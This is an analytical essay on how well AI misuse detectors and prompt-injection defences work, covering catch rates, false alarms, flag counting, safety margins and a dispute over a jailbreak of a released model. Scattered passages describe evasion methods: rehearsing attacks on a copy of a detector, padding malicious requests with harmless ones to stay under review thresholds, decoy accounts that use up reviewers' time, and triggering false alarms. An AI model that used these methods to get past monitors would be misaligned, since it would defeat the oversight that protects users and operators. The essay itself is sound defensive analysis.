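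Web developers expect better than 99% because they can get it against some attacks. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form on a website, and a badly written site runs it. David C explains that developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which stop the database from treating the typed text as a command. A language model has no such boundary, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whether that text came from its user or from a stranger. David C concludes that there may never be a complete fix, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI has conceded much the same.

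The second part of Willison's case is about the damage a single miss can do. In an interview with RedMonk, an analyst firm, he distinguished moderation, which stops a model from saying bad things, from security, which stops an attack from making it leak private data or misuse its tools. A moderation filter that misses one rude answer in 100 has done most of its job, but a filter that guards a password has failed completely after one miss. Greenblatt can accept a 5% catch rate because his bioterrorist needs 100 answers and loses everything when caught once. Willison rejects 95% because someone stealing passwords by email needs only one success and loses nothing by failing.

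A catch rate also depends on which attacks the vendor counted. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model, Qwen3-4B, once on 7,132 working attacks found by one automated tool and once on 4,282 found by another. The version trained on the larger collection did worse against three unfamiliar attacks, with up to 47.5% of tasks hijacked against 27.5% for the other. The researchers tested only 40 tasks, chosen because they were easy to attack, but the version trained on the larger collection also did worse in two of their three other comparisons. They think many of the attacks in that collection were rewordings of the same few tricks. A vendor could therefore truthfully claim to have caught thousands of attacks after testing only a few kinds of attack.

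Companies that deploy filters mostly accept these points. Anthropic calls even a 1% success rate a "meaningful risk", but defends filters because they remove most of the attacks that would otherwise work. It tested Claude's browser extension with an automated attacker that combines techniques known to be effective and gets 100 attempts in each environment. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

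| Model | No safeguards | Older safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The older safeguards barely reduced the rate, while the improved ones cut it by a factor of five to seven for every model. Anthropic also says that human experts consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems, so a skilled person might succeed more often than these figures indicate.

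Developers have since reported lower rates for newer models, each in its own tests. In Google's tests, Gemini 4 Argon followed injected instructions in 0.7% of cases, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks in the chat but on 3.77% of those hidden in content that agents processed. So the model was about 75 times as likely to fail on the hidden attacks, where the attacker has no account.

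Willison prefers to design agents so that a hijacked one can't do serious harm. According to a paper on design patterns that he quotes, once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions". He admits that such designs don't help end users. They also limit what the agent can do. Under a strict version of the rule, an assistant that had read a stranger's email couldn't then reply on its own, which is part of what people want from an assistant. The disagreement is largely about how much of that usefulness to give up.

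### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Official advice has moved much closer to Willison's view. David C tells developers to assume that an attacker can directly use every tool the model can call, and to protect the system mainly with fixed rules outside the model. He warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and against lists of forbidden phrases, since there are endless ways to reword an attack. He says a task may not suit a language model if the organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

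OpenAI is similarly doubtful about filters placed between an agent and the outside world. It says they don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will fool the worker, so the company caps the refunds. OpenAI therefore looks for places where an attacker could combine a source (a way for outsiders to influence the agent) with a sink (an ability that is dangerous in the wrong hands). One safeguard, Safe Url, is designed to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for permission to send it, or blocks the transmission.

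Google uses detectors and also limits what an agent can do when they miss an attack. *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes classifiers that scan web pages, emails and files before the main model sees them. "Because no detector catches every injection attempt", fixed rules also restrict which links the agent can open or pass information to. Parker describes a design for Chrome that separates the sites an agent may only read from those where it may also click and type. This prevents an agent taken over by a hostile page from acting on an unrelated site, such as the user's bank. Google began with a simpler version that tracks only the sites where the agent may click and type.

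Fixed rules can't foresee everything, so Google also uses AI models to judge proposed actions. Chrome's judge receives only a description of the action and never the web page, so a hostile page can't address it directly. Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026) describes a Google product for businesses whose judge compares each tool call with the company's written policies and the user's request, taking the conversation into account. In Google's example, a finance agent reads a planning document containing a hidden instruction to delete some drafts, and the judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it. Google warns that the judge's verdicts may vary and recommends using other controls alongside it. This judge has more context than Chrome's, but hostile text may have a better chance of reaching it.

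Judging the action also lets the agent keep working. In the Qwen3-4B experiments, the detector PromptGuard discarded every email or document it flagged, including data the agent needed. PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than the researchers' own method, which trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user, but under one attack the agent using PromptGuard finished only 16.19% of its tasks. An attacker who can't steal anything from such an agent can still stop it from doing its job.

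Most of these products rely on the user as a last safeguard. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's browser has a mode in which users must confirm sensitive actions such as payments, and another that works without their passwords. Confirmation helps only if people read what they are confirming, and someone who has approved twenty harmless requests will probably approve the next one too. Google tries to avoid this by asking users to confirm only actions with real-world consequences.

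When Anthropic first tested its Chrome extension in 2025, limits of this kind, including confirmations and blocked categories of site, helped cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. Nearly half of the previously successful attacks still worked, so limits need as much testing as detectors do.

### Practising on a private copy

An attacker can also hide failed attempts by making them somewhere else. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) gives the example of a guarded building where a camera checks each visitor's face against a list of permitted people. An intruder can wear glasses patterned to fool the system, but someone who keeps turning up in different glasses is likely to get arrested. If the face-recognition system is on sale, the intruder can buy one, test glasses at home, and visit the building once with a pair that works.

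In the earlier example with $200 identities, finding a bypass on the live system took about 50 attempts and cost about $1,200. An attacker with an exact copy of the detector can make the same 50 attempts on their own computer and send the real system only the one that works. They pay for one identity and some computing, and the catch rate on failed attempts no longer matters. If a company screens requests with an open-weight detector, anyone can download it and do this, though they would still have to get past the company's other safeguards.

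Goodfellow argues that a detector can do harm when the attacker has no account to lose. His example is a program that identifies fake images with 99% accuracy. Someone who wants to damage a politician can upload different fakes from anonymous accounts until the program accepts one. The program's approval then makes that fake more credible than it would have been without the program.

### Goodfellow's moving target

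Goodfellow's proposal was to make models that keep changing after their release. He starts with a very simple attack, in which the attacker shows a classifier ordinary pictures until it makes a mistake and then repeats that picture for ever. If the classifier is wrong on a share r of ordinary pictures, the first mistake takes 1/r attempts on average. Over m attempts, the error rate is therefore about

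(m − 1/r) / m.

With r = 2% and m = 10,000, the attacker finds a mistake after about 50 pictures, and the classifier is wrong about 99.5% of the time. To keep the error rate to 5%, r would have to be about 0.01%, which Goodfellow thinks is out of reach for many tasks.

Randomness by itself doesn't solve this. If a model picks its answer at random with fixed odds, the attacker can look for a picture on which the right answer isn't the most likely one. Submitting that picture repeatedly produces an error at least half the time. Allowing the model to decline some pictures lowers r, but the attacker still has something to find as long as r is above zero.

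Goodfellow then offers a deliberately crude alternative, a classifier that memorises every input and declines to classify any repeat. The attacker can no longer reuse a mistake, so the error rate stays at or below r. He doesn't recommend it for real use, because two people who receive the same legitimate email might both ask whether it is spam, and an attacker could avoid an exact match with small variations. Later stateful defences such as Blacklight looked for approximate matches, but Feng and colleagues got past those too.

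The memorising classifier also fails if the attacker has a copy of it, because they can privately collect thousands of different mistakes and then present each one once. Goodfellow hoped for a better version that changes so unpredictably that even complete knowledge of the model on one day soon goes out of date, but he had no design for it. He expected that changing models would also need query limits, so that attackers can't find weaknesses faster than updates remove them, and he suspected that leaving out any necessary part could make the whole defence worthless.

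An update helps more when fewer old attacks survive it. If an attack has a 90% chance of surviving each weekly update, it lasts ten weeks on average, and if the chance is 50%, it lasts two. Updating more often with nearly identical detectors therefore achieves little. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that Google can quickly block a new attack by changing a rule, such as one that matches a text pattern. It then generates variants of the attack and retrains its classifiers on them, which takes longer. The quick rule should stop people who copy an attack word for word, though it has the weakness David C sees in lists of forbidden phrases. Retraining could stop more if the variants contain new ideas, not only new wording.

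Making random choices each time a system is used can help against attackers who need many successes. Suppose a system picks one of five detectors at random for each message, and an attacker who has practised on all five finds a disguise that beats four of them. A single attempt works 80% of the time, so the randomness hardly matters to someone who needs one answer. The chance of getting ten answers without a failure is 11%, and the chance of getting 100 is about two in ten billion. If the attacker finds a disguise that beats all five, the random choice adds nothing.

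### What secrecy can and can't do

The most obvious way to stop attackers from practicing in private is to keep the detector secret. This conflicts with Kerckhoffs' principle, but Carlini and colleagues make an exception for secrets that can be replaced, which might cover a detector's parameters because a company can train a new version. Secrecy also did little to protect MELON in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

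Even so, an undisclosed detector can force attackers to make some of their mistakes where the operator can see them. The better they can imitate the detector, the fewer of these mistakes they make. Suppose an attacker builds an imitation at home, half of the attacks that beat it also beat the real detector, and 5% of live attempts lead to a ban. The attacker then has a 91% chance of succeeding before the first ban. The chance is 17% for an attacker with no imitation, if 2% of attempts succeed and 10% lead to a ban. If the imitation is poor, so that only 5% of its attacks carry over and 10% of attempts lead to a ban, the chance is 33%. Secrecy therefore helps an operator who watches for failed attempts and acts on them much more than one who only refuses the request.

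Defenders can practise in private too. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find attacks and used its prompt injections in training GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to them. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from its deployed models so that adversaries can't use it. But a model's resistance to GPT-Red is limited evidence that it would resist other attackers, and outside researchers can't easily check a detector that they aren't allowed to see. Bounties partly address this by giving people who practise in private a reason to report what they find. Google, for example, offers up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate a breach of the security boundaries around Chrome's agent.

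## What do false alarms cost, and how many can a defender afford?

An operator who wants to act on failed attacks has to find them among the requests of honest users, who far outnumber attackers. Suppose a company receives ten million requests a day, ten of them malicious, and its detector catches half of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones. It raises five true alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day, so a flagged request has about one chance in 2,000 of being malicious.

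Catching more attacks barely helps. Even if the detector caught all ten, only one alarm in 1,000 would be real. Its false positive rate would have to fall to one in two million for half of the alarms to be real while it still caught five attacks.

### The base-rate fallacy

People who judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy, and forget how rare attacks are, commit the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied the idea to software that searches a computer network's logs for intruders. If m is the share of events that are malicious, d the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then

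share of alarms that are real = (m × d) / (m × d + (1 − m) × f).

Axelsson imagined a small network that produced a million log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false positive rate, a detector that caught only 70% of intrusions would have 58% real alarms, so the false positive rate matters far more than the true positive rate. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson thought nobody would care about them anymore.

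He supported this with studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships, as he had no experiments on security staff. Those studies suggested that most operators lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. He also cited advice from 1948 that burglars should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

### Refusing costs less than banning

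How many false alarms a company can afford depends on what it does when it flags a request. If a wrongly refused request costs an honest user 50 cents' worth of time (an invented figure), the 10,000 false alarms cost $5,000 a day. Refusing is then worthwhile if stopping a malicious request prevents more than $1,000 of harm on average, which is plausible for requests about weapons but unlikely for requests about rude jokes. If the company instead banned everyone it flagged, and a wrongful ban cost $200, stopping a malicious request would have to prevent more than $400,000 of harm on average to justify the policy.

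A company can therefore refuse requests on weak evidence, but should wait for stronger evidence before banning anyone. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an operations research paper, takes a similar position. Acting on every signal is expensive when few users are hackers, and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, so the paper analyses policies that wait for further signals before responding.

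### Counting flags per account

Waiting for multiple flags before reviewing an account works because an honest user rarely triggers several false alarms by chance. Suppose the ten million requests come from 100,000 accounts that send 100 each, and ten of the accounts belong to attackers, who send only malicious requests. The detector flags 5% of malicious requests and 0.1% of honest ones. The table shows what happens if the company reviews an account only after a given number of flags.

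| Flags before review | Honest users who reach it | Attackers who reach it | Honest accounts to review | Attackers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 99.4% | about 9,500 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 0.46% | 96% | about 460 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 0.015% | 88% | 15 | 8.8 |
| 5 | under 0.0001% | 56% | almost none | 5.6 |

If reviewers read every flagged request, about one in 200 would come from an attacker. With the same detector, if they wait until an account has three flags, they would have about 24 accounts to read, and more than a third would belong to attackers. Anthropic seems to do something like this. Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (2025) quotes the company's Jared Kaplan as saying that it "offboards" users who consistently try to jailbreak its models.

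Counting flags doesn't help against an attacker who needs only one answer, because one request can't produce three flags. The threshold also has to rise with the number of requests. An honest user who sends 1,000 has an 8% chance of at least three false alarms, and one who sends 10,000, as a programmer running AI agents easily can, will almost certainly have at least three.

Attackers can exploit a higher threshold for people who send many requests. If an attacker mixes the 100 malicious requests with 900 harmless ones, and the company requires seven flags from anyone who sends 1,000, the chance of a review falls from 88% to about 38%. The extra requests would cost $45 at the earlier price of five cents each. The company could respond by giving more weight to flags that concern the same subject, since the malicious requests, unlike the harmless ones, have to contribute to a single project.

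### Honest users with suspicious jobs

Some honest users trigger more false alarms than others, but the figures in the table are calculated as if false alarms were spread randomly among all honest users. Biologists and security workers ask about viruses and software weaknesses every day, so the detector may flag them as often as it flags an attacker.

Suppose 1% of accounts belong to such specialists, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of their requests and 0.05% of everyone else's. The overall false positive rate is still about 0.1%, but the number of honest accounts that reach three flags rises from 15 to about 880. Nearly all of them belong to specialists, and only one reviewed account in 100 belongs to an attacker. A company that measured only its average false positive rate would not predict this increase.

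Flags also cluster within a conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that its classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. If the user tries again while the original request is still in the conversation, the classifiers may block the new attempt too. Because one misjudged document can cause several flags, counting flagged conversations makes more sense than counting flagged requests.

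Reviewers often can't tell from a conversation whether a user means harm. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked several researchers whose work with Claude might have supported biological weapons. One had asked for help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and evades immunity. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, the company could not determine whether the researchers meant harm. It acted because they combined sensitive research with efforts to hide where they were and what the work was for. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Anthropic banned some accounts and restricted others to older, weaker models, a milder penalty for a user who may be innocent.

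Concealment is useful evidence of bad intent because ordinary biologists have little reason to disguise their work. If a company refuses too many of their legitimate questions, they have a reason to do so, and concealment becomes weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work, and describes a less restricted service for vetted institutions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes separate verification programmes for life scientists and security teams. These programmes depend on the identity checks discussed earlier, and they help most when the company also stops counting the flags that a verified user's work is expected to trigger.

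### Review budgets

At five minutes each, 10,000 flagged requests take 833 hours to read, or a day's work for about 104 people. A company with ten reviewers can read about a tenth of them. If the reviewers choose at random, they see one true alarm every two days and catch only one in 20 malicious requests, even though the detector flags half. The company would do better to set the threshold so that the detector raises no more alarms than its staff can read.

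Researchers have begun to test monitors under a limit on false alarms. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compiles about 6,200 conversations between users and AI agents. Some contain a harmful project split into innocent-looking requests, and others contain a prompt injection. A monitor scores how suspicious each conversation is as it unfolds. The researchers then choose the threshold that catches the most harmful conversations while flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones.

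They rejected the popular F1 score because it depends on how common attacks are. F1 is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the share of alarms that are real. The detector at the start of this section would score 0.67 on a test set where half the requests were malicious, and about 0.001 on the company's real traffic.

Within the 10% budget, a monitor that looked at one message at a time flagged 78% of the split-up projects, and one that read the whole conversation so far flagged 96%. But if the ten million daily requests formed a million conversations, flagging 10% would mean 100,000 reviews a day, which would take more than 1,000 people. That many flags may be acceptable if another program does the next check, as in Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system, but it is far too many for people to read.

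Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first flag came at a useful time, after the agent's first harmful commitment but before the project was complete. On split-up projects, the best monitor's first flag came in that window only half the time, mostly because monitors flagged too early, often over harmless preparatory steps. A reviewer who opened the conversation at that point might see nothing wrong and clear it.

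Pramod and colleagues found that, on most of the models they tried, monitors also flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations in which the agent refused as soon as the request became harmful. They count these alarms as false because no harm followed. That is reasonable if an alarm interrupts the agent or takes up a reviewer's time. But if a company counts flags per account, the alarm is still good evidence, because the user asked for something harmful even though the agent refused.

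### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately accepted more false alarms when it launched Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, in June 2026. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, a band it calls the "safety margin" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin is meant to absorb weak jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for danger, truly harmful ones score above 70, and a jailbreak lowers the score by 20 points. If the classifier blocks everything above 60, jailbroken requests with true scores up to 80 get through, including some harmful ones. Lowering the threshold to 40 stops all the harmful ones, but it also blocks honest requests that score between 40 and 60. A jailbreak that lowers the score by 40 points would get harmful requests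 past either threshold.

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. It blocks prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as penetration testing, in which security workers break into a system with its owner's permission. It allows harmless uses, such as debugging. The fourth group, "low-risk dual use", includes finding weaknesses that other models can already find. Anthropic doesn't consider this group very worrying but still blocks a large fraction of it as part of the margin.

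The margin also affects what counts as a successful attack. The US government restricted Fable 5 in June because Amazon researchers had used a jailbreak to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that the jailbreak reached only into the margin. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and admitted that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. A company can't expect much credit for its margin if it widens the margin after every breach.

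At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A detector that flagged 0.1% of exchanges would trigger in about 5% of sessions of 50 exchanges. Specialists would again have seen a higher rate than the average, because Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology questions, including ordinary ones about health.

In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to permit more harmless uses, consulted experts, and retrained it on new examples. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology blocks in the company's tests. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results should see far fewer blocks, but the model still declines questions on virology, toxicology and the design of molecules. The crudeness of the classifier is only part of the difficulty, because legitimate medical research can also involve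 toxins. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

The 85% figure could reflect a classifier that better distinguishes harmless from dangerous questions, a smaller margin, or both. Anthropic says it confirmed that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate from before or after the change. If the margin shrank, weak jailbreaks will reach further than they did in June. Anthropic said in September that some users would also see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

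Anthropic makes false alarms less harmful by sending blocked requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. Someone with a question about a school biology lesson still gets a good answer, but a virologist who needs the strongest model does not. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology.

Users can't report a false alarm they don't know about, so it helps to show them when a safeguard has acted. Fable 5 originally had a hidden safeguard against some work on developing advanced language models. After complaints, the company made the safeguard visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff".

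### Keeping the evidence

Counting flags also requires keeping records. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customers' prompts and answers for at least 30 days, to catch misuse spread over many sessions and accounts. Customers who wanted the model could no longer have "zero data retention", an arrangement under which the company keeps nothing.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) acknowledges that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the data retention policy difficult. Some hold privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports that only certain people may see. Under the replacement policy, customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage, where Anthropic's software searches it for signs of misuse and sends any flags to the customer's staff. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable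 5.1* (2026) reports that, a month earlier, OpenAI had announced its own system for monitoring without keeping prompts.

Sending alarms to the customer also shifts the review work to its staff, who know which of their colleagues are meant to be studying viruses. This should work well against stolen passwords and rogue employees. It is less effective if the customer is the attacker, because the alarm then goes to the attacker.

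Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use the models with no data retention, while classifiers still check their requests in real time. Without retention, Anthropic is less able to connect those customers' requests over time. Even with a 30-day record, an attacker who sends one malicious request a day for 100 days has only about 30 in the record at once. The chance of at least three flags is 19% among any given 30 requests, compared with 88% among all 100. Keeping data longer would catch more patient attackers, but it would also expose more of other users' conversations if the data leaked.

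### Alarms that attackers set off on purpose

Axelsson expected attackers to start targeting the detectors themselves. One way to do this is to provoke false alarms. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) showed in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* that about 30 characters of harmless-looking text could make the open-weight detector Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of legitimate requests. They assumed the attacker has a copy of the detector and can insert the text into the victim's requests, for example by tampering with the victim's software. Losing an AI system this way could do real damage in a hospital or a bank.

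An attacker who can tamper with a victim's software could break it instead of triggering false alarms, though Zhang and colleagues point out that false alarms are harder to notice. The threat is wider for detectors that check web pages and emails, because strangers can write those. If the operator counts alarms per account, hostile emails could get an innocent user banned. The operator can prevent this by recording which text triggered each alarm and counting only alarms from text the user typed, but then an attacker could put a forbidden request in a file and claim that someone else wrote it.

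Attackers can also use up the review budget with decoy accounts. A decoy that sends three blatantly forbidden requests costs 41 cents, at 26 cents for the account and five cents a request. A thousand of them would cost $410 and raise the number of accounts to review each day from 24 to 1,024, or about 85 hours of reading. The operator can ban blatant decoys automatically, so the attacker would need subtler ones that take human judgement. Charging for refused requests makes a flood more expensive. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, including those blocked by the biology classifier, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". It limits these charges to subjects where it says its false positive rates are lowest, but honest users blocked by mistake in those subjects pay too.

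### False confidence

A detector can also make its operator careless, especially when attacks are rare. The detector at the start of this section is right about 99.9% of requests, but a program that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9999% of them. The operator also learns little from the absence of an alarm, since one request in a million is malicious before screening and one in two million is malicious among those the detector passes. The fact that practically all unflagged traffic is harmless is therefore almost no evidence of how well the detector works.

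Testing on one kind of attack can mislead in the same way. Pramod and colleagues report a monitor that, given one harmful and one harmless conversation, gave the harmful one the higher score 96% of the time when the harm came from split-up projects. For prompt injections the figure was 52%, little better than chance. A developer who had tested only on split-up projects would have had good reason to trust a monitor that could barely tell prompt injections from harmless conversations. Pramod and colleagues warn that good results on their benchmark are not evidence that the monitors are robust to a deliberate adversary or ready to control real traffic.

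Sceptics are right that a detector that works can still leave a company worse off, if the company uses it to replace other defences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector prevents half of the harm from misuse and a team investigating suspicious accounts prevents 60% of whatever remains. Together they leave 20% of the harm. If the company installs the detector and disbands the team to save money, 50% of the harm remains, compared with 40% if it had kept the team and never installed the detector.

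Outsiders can't easily tell how often companies make this mistake, because they seldom learn which precautions a company considered and dropped. Anthropic describes its classifiers as one layer among several, alongside access controls, training and later analysis of conversations. It also says that probably no model can ever be fully robust to jailbreaks. Those statements are easy to make, and better evidence would come from testing the other layers with the classifiers switched off and publishing whether they get stronger or weaker from one model to the next.

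## How good must an imperfect safeguard be before a model is released behind it?

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, behind the strongest safeguards Anthropic had used. Three days after the release, the US government restricted both models because it had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, though nobody had agreed beforehand how good those safeguards had to be.

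### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

On June 12 the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from using either model. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

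The government acted after hearing about the Amazon researchers' report. Fable 5 had identified software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

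Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding. If the remaining 1% of attempts worked and were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in 69 tries. The true bypass rate could be well below 1%, because Anthropic says that the model may still give some information in a very small fraction of cases, but too little to help an attacker.

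Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could find the same vulnerabilities. Someone who tries the Amazon technique now may get much the same answer from the weaker model, unless it refuses. So the new classifier reduces harm only if the technique could also have made Fable 5 do something that Opus 4.8 can't.

### Was the bypass minor?

The government had reason to worry, because only the safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes the government's concern as a national security risk, since a jailbreak could put those abilities in the wrong hands. Testers from Anthropic, the US and UK governments and outside companies spent thousands of hours on the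 model before its launch, yet the government received a report of a bypass within three days of the launch.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was minor. It said the researchers had in effect asked the model to read some code and fix the bugs. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The request also fell within the classifiers' safety margin.

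Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, every leading developer would have to stop releasing new models. Anthropic aims to keep jailbreaks either narrow or expensive, and to detect and shut down those that succeed. It wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

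The argument about full resistance is hard to dispute, since skilled testers have eventually beaten almost every safeguard they have studied. But it doesn't settle which bypasses are serious enough to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic judged this by comparison with other models, which shows that the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report were ordinary. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes cover only the vulnerabilities in the report. To learn whether the technique could do more, testers would have to try it on code where only Mythos 5 finds the flaws.

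Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's testers thought well of safeguards that the government had just treated as inadequate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also attributes this verdict to Anthropic rather than directly to CAISI. Resilient Cyber credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, but Anthropic does not say in its post that CAISI verified it.

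Outsiders criticised both sides. Techzine agreed that the bypass was minor, though it admitted knowing few specifics, and called the US response outsized. It also accused Anthropic of trying to write the whole industry's rules for its own gain. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that someone had bypassed the safeguards within days. His readers took this to refer to a separate claim by a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator. One reader doubted that it mattered much, because Pliny seemed to have needed all his tricks and a great deal of experience that most users lack.

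### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no common measure of how bad a jailbreak is. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic proposed one that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and in July Anthropic published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four criteria determine the level:

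- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

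The scorer adds up the ratings to get a provisional level, which people may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the technique is narrow but has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon. Scoring stops at CJS-0 if the capability gain is zero. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had led a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

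Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would probably score zero too. It was easy to use, but that would not affect the score. The scale therefore leads to the same conclusion Anthropic had already reached in June, which is a good reason for someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

In Anthropic's June outline, a jailbreak that takes skilled prompting and many retries scores low on ease of weaponization, and one that works on the first or second try scores high. This scoring makes sense only if retries cost the attacker something. In the earlier example, 50 tries cost the attacker $2.50 if nobody acts on the failures, but about $1,200 if bans use up $200 identities. Both cases could get the same low score, because none of the four criteria covers how often the operator catches failed attempts.

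Measuring capability gain against existing tools can also miss a risk that several companies create together. Suppose four companies release equally capable models behind equally weak safeguards. A jailbreak of any one model gives attackers nothing they couldn't get by jailbreaking another, so each jailbreak scores zero, even though the four companies together have made the capability available.

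Resilient Cyber compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years, security teams used CVSS scores to decide what to fix first, even though the scores don't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected computer does. The US government has since dropped its CVSS-based deadlines for fixing flaws. A jailbreak score could mislead in the same way, because a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is far less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers. Resilient Cyber, whose author helped found a competing project, OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, also wants an independent body to own the scale.

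### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm whether Anthropic was involved. Both frameworks measure capability gain against the tools available at the time.

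Techzine noted that Anthropic's list of partners did not include OpenAI. The Forum has wider backing, and Kumari, in *Explained*, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among its members. But the companies whose models would be scored still control the scale.

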